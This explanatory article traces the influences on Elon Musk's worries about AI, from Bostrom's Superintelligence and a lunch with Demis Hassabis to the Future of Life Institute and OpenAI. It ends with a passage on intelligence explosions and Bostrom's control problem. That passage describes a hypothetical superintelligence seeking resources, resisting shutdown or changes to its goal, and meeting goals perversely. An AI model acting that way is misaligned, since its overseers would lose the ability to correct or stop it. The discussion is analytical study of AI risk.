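# Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and the other influences on Elon Musk's worries about AI

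## How Musk came to worry about AI, and what he credited

On the weekend of 2–3 August 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended a book on AI to his Twitter followers. "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom," he wrote. "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second post he wrote that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reprinted both posts in full.

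Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who also trained in physics and computational neuroscience. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Much of its work concerned existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophes in general, and grew until it replaced that book.

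Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. He expects it to follow, perhaps quickly, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, because an AGI could help to improve itself. High intelligence alone would not make the machine care about people, and its only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. A superintelligence pursuing almost any goal of that kind without limit would have uses for the matter and energy that humans depend on, so its makers need to get its goals right before they build it.

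Musk had been worrying about AI, and spending money because of that worry, for about two years before he recommended *Superintelligence*. But by May 2015 journalists were introducing Bostrom as the source of Musk's alarm, as in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*.

### The lunch at SpaceX

Musk met Demis Hassabis in 2012, at a conference organised by the investor Peter Thiel's fund. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, had co-founded the London company DeepMind two years earlier to build AGI. He visited Musk's rocket factory, where the two men talked in the canteen. In Isaacson's account (*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, 2023), Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add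 AI to the list, and Musk said nothing for almost a minute.

Two other accounts give sharper versions of Hassabis's reply. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times reconstruction, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that Hassabis said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. They write that Musk had not thought of that danger. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a biography of Hassabis, told the story in 2026 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his version, Hassabis said that if the AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would build its own rocket. The three accounts are not all independent, since Isaacson quotes Hassabis and Mallaby interviewed him at length. But they agree that the idea of intelligent machines was less new to Musk than the thought that his Mars plan, which he meant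 as a safeguard against catastrophe, would not protect people from them.

Musk has claimed an earlier interest in AI. In an interview at Stanford in October 2015, he recalled deciding in college that AI was one of the few things that would greatly affect humanity, along with the internet, sustainable energy, life on several planets and genetics. He called AI and genetics double-edged. He gave this account after he had become famous for worrying about AI, but it is compatible with the lunch, since he could have thought AI important for twenty years without imagining that it might follow his rockets.

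Some of Bostrom's thinking may still have reached Musk second-hand in 2012, through the lunch with Hassabis. Hassabis had reached Thiel, his first major investor, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had come to fear the technology. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had belonged to the same online community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to improve human bodies and lengthen lives), often corresponded, and wrote research together. However, Hassabis doesn't mention Bostrom in any of the three accounts of the lunch.

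### DeepMind, Page and Google

According to Isaacson, Musk put $5 million into DeepMind soon afterwards to monitor what the company was doing. This broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

A few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, a friend of more than a decade at whose house in Palo Alto he often stayed. Isaacson writes that Musk came to raise the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night talks, and that Page was dismissive. Mentioning the company may have worked against Musk's interests. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of Mallaby's biography, Musk's bragging about his stake brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Metz and colleagues attribute Page's interest to a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games.

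Musk's quarrel with Larry Page at Musk's birthday party, the best-known scene between the two men, is not reliable evidence of what Musk thought before the book, because accounts differ on its date. Isaacson places it in 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk also dated his clash with Page to 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026.

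At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind, and he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". Google still bought the company, for about $650 million, and announced the purchase in January 2014.

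Mallaby says that Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, and that Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the computing power that AI research needs. Mallaby also says Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, a less flattering motive than the fear Isaacson describes. The closet call is consistent with either motive, but it does show that by the winter of 2013–14 Musk thought AI important enough to try to outbid Google for DeepMind.

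### "The AI will chase us there"

Musk first spoke publicly about the danger a few months later, half-jokingly. Emerj, an AI research and media company, compiled a dated list of his statements on AI risk up to April 2017. It opens with a filmed conversation on 12 April 2014 between Musk and the investor Steve Jurvetson, in which they joked about *The Terminator*. SpaceX's data centre was named Cyberdyne Systems, after the company in those films whose software turns on humanity.

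Musk was more direct on 17 June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had invested, without looking for a return, in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up working towards human-level vision, language and motor control. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. He saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there", according to the longer quotations in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, and he again mentioned *The Terminator*, along with Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. Newman (2014), in *Elon Musk*, a report for TIME, found him short of ideas about what to do; when asked, Musk had said he did not know.

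Then one of the presenters, Kelly Evans, suggested that people could escape to Mars. "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," Musk answered. This is Hassabis's point from the canteen, and Musk made it on television years before Isaacson, the New York Times or Mallaby published the anecdote. His answer is the best evidence that the conversation went roughly as they tell it and that Musk remembered it.

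### The book and the rest of the shelf

*Superintelligence* was not yet on sale when Musk gave that interview. Oxford University Press published it in Britain in July 2014, and it reached American shops on 1 September. Newcomb (2014) states in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, an ABC News report of 4 August, that Musk posted his warning after reading the book. If so, he had either an advance copy or a British one. Newcomb gives no source and may have inferred this from Musk's words "worth reading". That is a fair inference, but it does not show how much of the book Musk had read or how closely. Unless he had seen a draft, nothing he said in April or June can have come from it. But between June and August he went from film jokes to a comparison with nuclear weapons, and it is reasonable to suspect that the book contributed to the change.

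Musk also told his followers to read James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, a report from the same week. Barrat, a documentary maker, argues that a self-improving machine with a goal will try to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever its makers built it for. Bostrom makes much the same argument. Barrat's book was already out before the June interview, so it could have shaped what Musk said there, while Bostrom's could not, though nobody reported when Musk read Barrat's. Because the two books overlap, it is also risky to trace any of Musk's later remarks about machines and their goals to Bostrom alone.

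In early 2015 Musk twice praised an essay on AI by Tim Urban, who writes the illustrated blog Wait But Why. He called it a "good primer on the exponential advancement of technology, particularly AI" on 23 January and an "excellent and funny intro article about Artificial Superintelligence" on 26 February. Urban drew heavily on Bostrom and explained his ideas in plain, comic language that is much easier to read than Bostrom's own. Musk had given his own warning six months earlier, so Urban cannot have started his worry, but the posts show that he was still pointing people to Bostrom's ideas.

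Musk himself drew only some of the links between science fiction and his views. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk learns all the wrong lessons from Isaac Asimov’s Foundation Trilogy* quotes a 2017 interview in which he said the *Foundation* novels taught him that one should try to prolong civilisation, "minimize the probability of a dark age" and shorten any that comes. That lesson is close to the reason he gave Hassabis for going to Mars, and it doesn't involve AI. The link to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* is partly Isaacson's. He calls the novel the bible of Musk's childhood, and he noticed a likeness between its computer, built to find the answer to life, the universe and everything, and the "truth-seeking" AI that Musk wanted from his company xAI. (DeepMind's founders had the same fictional computer in mind when they chose their company's name.) Emerj guesses from the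 similarity between the words that Musk's October 2014 remark about "summoning the demon" owed something to Daniel Suarez's thriller *Daemon*, which had come up beneath the August post.

Musk uses films to illustrate his views on AI. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. In 2026 he told a jury that *The Terminator* was the outcome to avoid and *Star Trek* the one to want. In the reports of these occasions, he doesn't say that a film persuaded him of anything. SpaceX's drone ships are named after ships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a public tribute from Musk, but those novels present a hopeful picture of AI, in which superintelligent machines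 care for a happy society.

### Later mentions of Bostrom

Emerj's admittedly incomplete list contains no second occasion before May 2017 on which Musk named Bostrom. The most cited later case is from 24 May 2022 and concerns "Astronomical Waste", an essay Bostrom published in 2003. A 2025 Deccan Herald article on Musk's philosophy says he reposted a link to the essay "with this line: 'Likely the most important paper ever written'", which could easily be taken as Musk's own praise. Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), written within weeks of the event, makes clear that another user wrote the post and Musk retweeted it. The retweet is some sign that he approved of the praise.

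The essay starts from the premise that a universe with more good lives in it is a better one. Bostrom estimates that if humans settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, it could support about 10²³ lives per century. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He mainly concludes that humanity should be careful rather than hurry, because extinction would lose that entire future, while delay would lose only a tiny part of it.

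Salon treats the retweet as an endorsement and argues that Musk's career makes most sense if he is a follower of Bostrom's longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The dates weaken this argument, because Musk gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and founded SpaceX in 2002, before the essay existed. In 2022 he also recommended *What We Owe the Future*, by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, as "a close match to my philosophy", which implies that he already had that philosophy.

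Commentators also trace Musk's occasional talk of our living in a computer simulation to Bostrom, who set out the hypothesis in 2003. In *MUSKISM*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *Speaking Out of Place*, the historian Quinn Slobodian speaks of Musk's "adoption" of the theory and takes it to mean that most people are programmed parts and only a few are real players. Bostrom's hypothesis does not require that, and Slobodian is inferring how Musk thinks.

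Bostrom put Musk's 2014 recommendation on his website as a blurb for the book, but he has not claimed Musk as a disciple. In the interview with The Register, he resisted the role of prophet of doom that had come with the recommendation, saying that "both outcomes are on the table, the extremely good and the extremely bad". When the Deccan Herald's writer asked about Musk a decade later, Bostrom replied by email that Musk did not seem to follow any one school of thought and was "inclined to do his own thinking and to reach his own conclusions". Musk had just spent four bruising months in the Trump administration, and Bostrom might have had reasons to keep his distance. Still, Bostrom's institute had received some of Musk's money, and he had more to gain than most from saying that he had changed Musk's mind.

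## Musk's contacts with Bostrom, Tegmark and others in 2014 and 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about anything without first thinking seriously about what he could do about it. He had worried since he was fourteen that the power of technology was growing faster than people's wisdom. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes how he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit organisation during a book tour that January. They called it the Future of Life Institute (FLI), partly because Bostrom's institute was already called the Future of Humanity Institute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, joined them, and Tallinn offered up to $100,000 a year.

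About thirty students, professors and others met at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014. They agreed that FLI should first try to bring AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, into mainstream research. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested starting with an op-ed. Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed to write it with Wilczek and Tegmark. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington then put it at the top of the site's front page.

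Tegmark credits the op-ed with starting a wave of press coverage that lasted for the rest of the year, with Musk and Bill Gates "chiming in". He says Bostrom's book then intensified a debate that was already under way. He has the order right, but he is judging the influence of his own article. The op-ed cannot have started Musk's worry, because Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop Google from buying it before the op-ed appeared. It may have made the subject more respectable by the time Musk raised it on CNBC in June.

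### From the August post to the pledge

Tegmark writes that Musk "appeared on our radar" with the August post recommending *Superintelligence*. Tegmark got in touch, and the two spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, to attend a conference FLI was planning, and perhaps to pay for a research programme on AI safety. The book therefore affected what Musk did with his money, regardless of how much of it he believed or had even read, because his public recommendation attracted someone who had a use for his help.

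By 15 January 2015, Musk was also an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded (CSER, 2015).

Tegmark first met Musk in person in October 2014, at MIT, just after the symposium at which Musk spoke of "summoning the demon". Tegmark recalls that Musk had discussed space exploration for an hour and made the remark at the end, in answer to a student's off-topic question. Most of the press reported only that remark. Tegmark was trying to get AI researchers to discuss risk calmly, so he barred journalists from his conference and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

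The funding nearly fell through on 27 December, when Tegmark reached Musk on a bad phone line and heard him say, "I don't think this is gonna work." Musk feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. This worry was more considered than his jokes about *The Terminator*. They discussed the benefits of getting more AI researchers to work on safety, and then the call dropped. Musk then emailed to offer $5 million over three years, and added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

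### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Galef (2015) gave these dates in *January 2015 Newsletter*, within a month of the event, and called it FLI's first conference, though some web pages put it in 2014. Its purpose was to agree on research that people could start at once to make AI more beneficial. Tegmark knew that eminent researchers might not want to discuss a controversial subject at the invitation of outsiders, so he chose a beach resort in midwinter and the least alarming title he could think of. Tallinn's money made it free to attend. Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee.

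The participants included Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher whom Musk later recruited for OpenAI. Hassabis and Dileep George spoke for DeepMind and Vicarious, the two AI companies in which Musk had invested, in a session on how and when anyone might build human-level AI. When the organisers asked the AI researchers present by what year human-level AI would be at least 50% likely, the median answer was 2055.

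Musk and Bostrom appeared together on the afternoon of Sunday 4 January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists both as speakers, along with Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because the machine helps improve itself. The session also covered whether people could contain such a machine or make it friendly. It ended with a panel of Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, moderated by Tegmark. The institute posted Bostrom's slides but none from Musk, and the Chatham House Rule kept the discussion private.

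Tegmark and FLI describe no other direct contact between Musk and Bostrom in 2014 or 2015, including private conversations or correspondence. The two could easily have talked longer during the weekend at the resort, but by then Musk had already issued his warnings, joined FLI's board and promised the money. If Bostrom had persuaded him of anything by that point, it was probably through his published writing.

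Almost everyone at the conference signed an open letter. Its main point, in Tegmark's summary, was that researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", and it came with a list of research topics. Musk posted a link to the letter on 11 January. Headlines spoke of a robot uprising, although the most alarming word in the letter was "pitfalls". More than eight thousand people eventually signed it, including many prominent AI researchers, and FLI's volunteers had to remove signatures from "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

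Musk announced his gift at the end of the Sunday session, while Bostrom and the other panellists were still on stage. He had almost called it off that evening, because SpaceX was two days from an important launch and didn't want competing news about him. So he named no sum, and Tegmark asked the audience to keep the gift secret for at least nine days. Musk published the figure of $10 million on 15 January. He pointed out that leading AI researchers considered safety important and said he agreed with them, in a statement that Shead (2015) quoted later that year in *Future of Life*. He thus gave the researchers' views as his reason, although he had been worried for longer than most of them had been willing to say so in public.

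### Who paid for Bostrom's centre

FLI spent the first part of the money through an open competition. About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 projects. FLI announced the awards, worth about $7 million, on 1 July 2015. The projects' subjects included how machines could learn human preferences by observing people's behaviour, the effects of AI on the economy, and human control over weapons.

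The largest award went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom. He and FHI received $1.5 million to set it up, according to *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants* (Bostrom, 2015). The centre was to develop policies for governments and industry before anyone could build a machine with broadly superhuman abilities, because safety strategies might take decades to put in place.

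Accounts conflict on who paid for it. Shead reported that the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a California charity that looks for high-impact uses of donations. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credited both Open Philanthropy and Musk.

Open Philanthropy says it gave FLI $1,186,000 to support more of the proposals FLI had received, and did not reserve the money for the centre. The only other source was Musk's donation, capped at $6 million for this round. The centre's grant was $1.5 million, so at least $314,000 of it, just over a fifth, must have come from Musk. His share was probably much larger, because Open Philanthropy meant its grant for proposals that would otherwise have missed out, and the centre, which received the competition's largest award, is unlikely to have been one of them.

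Musk had given the money to FLI, and its reviewers, not Musk, chose Bostrom for the award. The competition did have ties to FHI. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an early version of Open Philanthropy's account, disclosed that an FHI research fellow, Daniel Dewey, was heavily involved in running it, and that five applicants had worked for FHI or held research posts there. Open Philanthropy had representatives at the meeting that made the final choices, and judged that the panel had decided on quality. The award shows that Musk was willing to fund the field in which Bostrom was a leading figure, but it is weak evidence of a personal tie. Bostrom praised the gift, telling Oxford's press office that "Elon - characteristically - decided to actually do something about it."

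### The quarrel in Napa

On 18 July 2015, less than three weeks after the awards, Musk and his wife, Talulah Riley, gave a party in the Napa Valley, where Tegmark and his wife had dinner with Larry Page and Page's wife. Later that night, after cocktails, Page and Musk began a debate about AI that lasted into the early hours and drew a growing circle of listeners.

Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He was more worried that fear of AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking him why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning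 he treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

Isaacson, in *The control key* (2023), dates this birthday-party quarrel to 2013. Metz and colleagues, whose sources included two of the guests, agree with Tegmark on July 2015, and report that Musk later called the insult "the last straw". The complaint in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarised in Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, places the exchange before Google acquired DeepMind, but in court Musk dated it to 2015. The complaint came out in 2024, a few months after Isaacson's biography, and both call the exchange "passionate", so Musk's lawyers may have taken the earlier date from the book.

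Tegmark's date is the most reliable because he was there, names the day, and published his account two years later, when no lawsuit could have influenced it. But Musk and Page had been arguing about AI for years, and they may well have had a similar quarrel in 2013 that Isaacson or his sources merged with this one.

The date of the quarrel affects what it could have caused. If it took place in 2013, it came before Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind, and Page's indifference to human extinction becomes one of the main sources of Musk's alarm, well ahead of Bostrom's book. Fortune told the story in that order in September 2023. If it took place in July 2015, Musk had already recommended *Superintelligence* almost a year earlier and given away his $10 million in January, so the insult could only have influenced what he did afterwards. Either way, Musk already distrusted Page at the end of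 2013, when he was telling Hassabis that Page should not control AI.

### DeepMind's board and the founding of OpenAI

A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and several AI researchers. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI, the lab that Musk and Altman founded with others at the end of 2015, to that dinner. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that he also met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears.

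Musk still had a formal connection with DeepMind. Its founders had made Google agree to an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee their work on AGI, and the board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, in a conference room just outside Musk's office. Hassabis came to regret Musk's invitation. According to a passage of Mallaby's biography that millicosm quotes, he was angry that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used them "to double-cross him" by backing OpenAI.

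Musk gave a simpler explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he said, as Roytburg reported. He lost the case the following month, when the jury found that he had filed it too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The emails from the case, however, show that Musk had agreed to help with Altman's new project before Page's insult. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman is planning the project by June 2015 and tells Musk that even his public support would help with recruiting. Musk replied "Agree on all" on 24 June, more than three weeks before the party that Tegmark describes. The insult may still have made Musk more determined. Musk's reply also makes Hassabis's complaint more serious, because it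 means that Musk hosted DeepMind's oversight board after he had begun backing another lab.

Musk had reason to favour the simple version in court, because a founding story about protecting humanity from Google supported his argument that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission. In April 2023, before he sued, he told the television host Tucker Carlson a looser version, which Fortune quoted. He said OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him late at night about AI safety, and had come to think that Page did not take it seriously enough. This version fits the dates better than the one about the insult.

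Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk told Isaacson that the friendship ended because he recruited Sutskever from Google, and he gave the same reason in a September 2025 deposition that PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes. If he is right, OpenAI's founding at least partly caused the break.

Musk's link with Tegmark lasted longer. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) records that in January 2017 Musk joined Bostrom and Hassabis on a panel that Tegmark moderated at the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s next big conference, in Asilomar, California. Musk later recommended Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as "a compelling guide", a phrase quoted in the publicity for FLI's podcast episode on the book. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than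 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

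## The intelligence explosion and the control problem in Musk's words

### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, almost fifty years before Bostrom's book. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*, and much of the book is about that condition.

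Bostrom's own contribution was to ask how fast the explosion would go. He wrote the answer as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of it. From then on, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

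The crossover may be a long way off even for a company that uses its own products. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, used Google as an example (Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 6*). If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, and Google makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time. Their next improvement comes slightly sooner, but the effect is too small to cause an intelligence explosion.

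How fast a machine's intelligence grows depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, and its intelligence, I, starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement equals I, so growth is exponential (I = eᵗ, with t in years) and intelligence doubles about every 0.69 years. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the rate equals I², and I = 1/(1 − t). If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and the machine gains only 1 each year.

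| Years | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite | 2 |

Bostrom's illustration assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as its intelligence rises, and that human researchers keep contributing a constant effort alongside the machine's own. The system's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, when it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and its capability becomes infinite at 18 months. A real machine would reach the physical limits of computing first.

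Bostrom had several reasons to think recalcitrance might be low once a machine reached human level. Its makers could buy more computers, the machine could read a whole library in weeks, or one missing insight might have been holding back a design that was otherwise ready. He thought the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades. Bostrom (2003) had already suggested, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that it might be "a matter of days rather than years".

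### Musk on the speed of AI

Musk's "boot loader" remark of August 2014 is closer to Good's "last invention" than to Bostrom's equation, because it implies nothing about how fast a machine would improve. He came nearer to Bostrom's mechanism on 8 October 2014, when Isaacson interviewed him on stage at Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit in San Francisco. Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014) quotes him as saying, "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing." He was particularly worried about a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement". Bostrom uses the same term for what happens after the crossover, but other writers on AI risk used it too, so the term alone doesn't show that Musk got it from *Superintelligence*.

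His later forecasts are more specific. In July 2023 he predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, according to Dazed. When he testified against OpenAI in April 2026, he defined AGI as AI "as smart as any human" and said "we are getting close" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He also expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year (The Journal, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*). That July he told The Economist that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, according to a summary SmokingJoe posted as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

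Bostrom's scale has similar landmarks, one for the ability of a single person and one for humanity as a whole. By Musk's dates, AI would pass the first by about 2027 and the second by about 2031. Bostrom would call a four-year gap a moderate takeoff. It is very fast compared with any earlier technology, but far slower than the takeoff over hours or days that made the book alarming, and it would leave governments some time to react.

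On 22 November 2026 Musk went further and wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is another name for the intelligence explosion. But he had also welcomed people to the singularity over a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, according to a news report that srmanuel reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026). Safer driving software is far from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Musk was probably using "singularity" to celebrate, so the post is poor evidence that he believes Bostrom's explosion has happened.

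### Doubts about a fast explosion

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the equation because he doubts that intelligence is one thing that a project can improve. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Progress then comes from many separate tools that many people build, and Hanson sees no single thing that one project could improve to get far ahead of everyone else. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly argues that the book's biggest weakness is how little Bostrom says about what intelligence is. This matters for the worked example because its curve depends entirely on measuring intelligence as a number.

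Grace accepted the equation but thought the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was weak. She checked one assumption, that more effort brings faster progress, against the history of renewable energy. Funding jumped in the early 1980s, yet the trends in the measures of progress she found hardly changed, and some were "shockingly straight". This is a single example, though she chose it before she knew the result. A commenter on her post also questioned the library argument, asking why a machine would reach human level without first reading most of the internet. That objection looks stronger now, because developers train language models on vast amounts of online text from the start. They have already used up much of the one-time gain that Bostrom expected a human-level machine to get from reading.

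The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity that may also limit human brains. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, quoted him in a generally admiring review of *Superintelligence* (Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). Bengio's wall would slow the machine's progress even more than in the right-hand column of the example, because difficulty would grow faster than intelligence.

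Bostrom replies that a fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance. Recalcitrance can even rise, as long as effort rises quickly enough, and after the crossover effort grows with the machine's intelligence. In the example, growth does keep accelerating, but only as long as recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence. Whether recalcitrance would rise that slowly is in dispute, and Bostrom admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve.

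There is now some evidence about effort. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) set out two readings of such figures. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people had used AI models to help build their successors for years, and said that attempts to have models train new systems had brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who now runs FLI, thought that AI companies were much closer to those leaps. Although a model's share of tasks only roughly indicates its share of the effort, 26% suggests that Anthropic was still short of Bostrom's crossover but no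 longer very far from it. The figure doesn't settle how recalcitrance behaves.

### Why an intelligent machine might not be kind

The control problem is how to ensure that a machine smarter than its makers does what they would want. Bostrom argues that intelligence need not bring good values with it, which makes the problem much harder. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, can go with almost any final goal. A machine could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it only to count grains of sand.

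Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on a brilliant machine to work out that killing people is wrong and therefore not do it. He first cites David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. His argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, though. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

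The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have strange goals. Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, explains why strange goals would be dangerous. Agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, better technology and greater intelligence, so it has reason to acquire all three. It also has reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would end the calculation. Modest goals are not necessarily safer, because a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

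Giving the machine a goal that mentions people doesn't solve the problem either, because the machine can satisfy the words of the goal in a way its makers would hate. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. In *Superintelligence*, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The most famous example of a goal met literally and disastrously is the paperclip maker, which Bostrom had described in 2003. It bears people no malice, but its only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it resists any attempt to change that aim.

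### The spam filter and the demon

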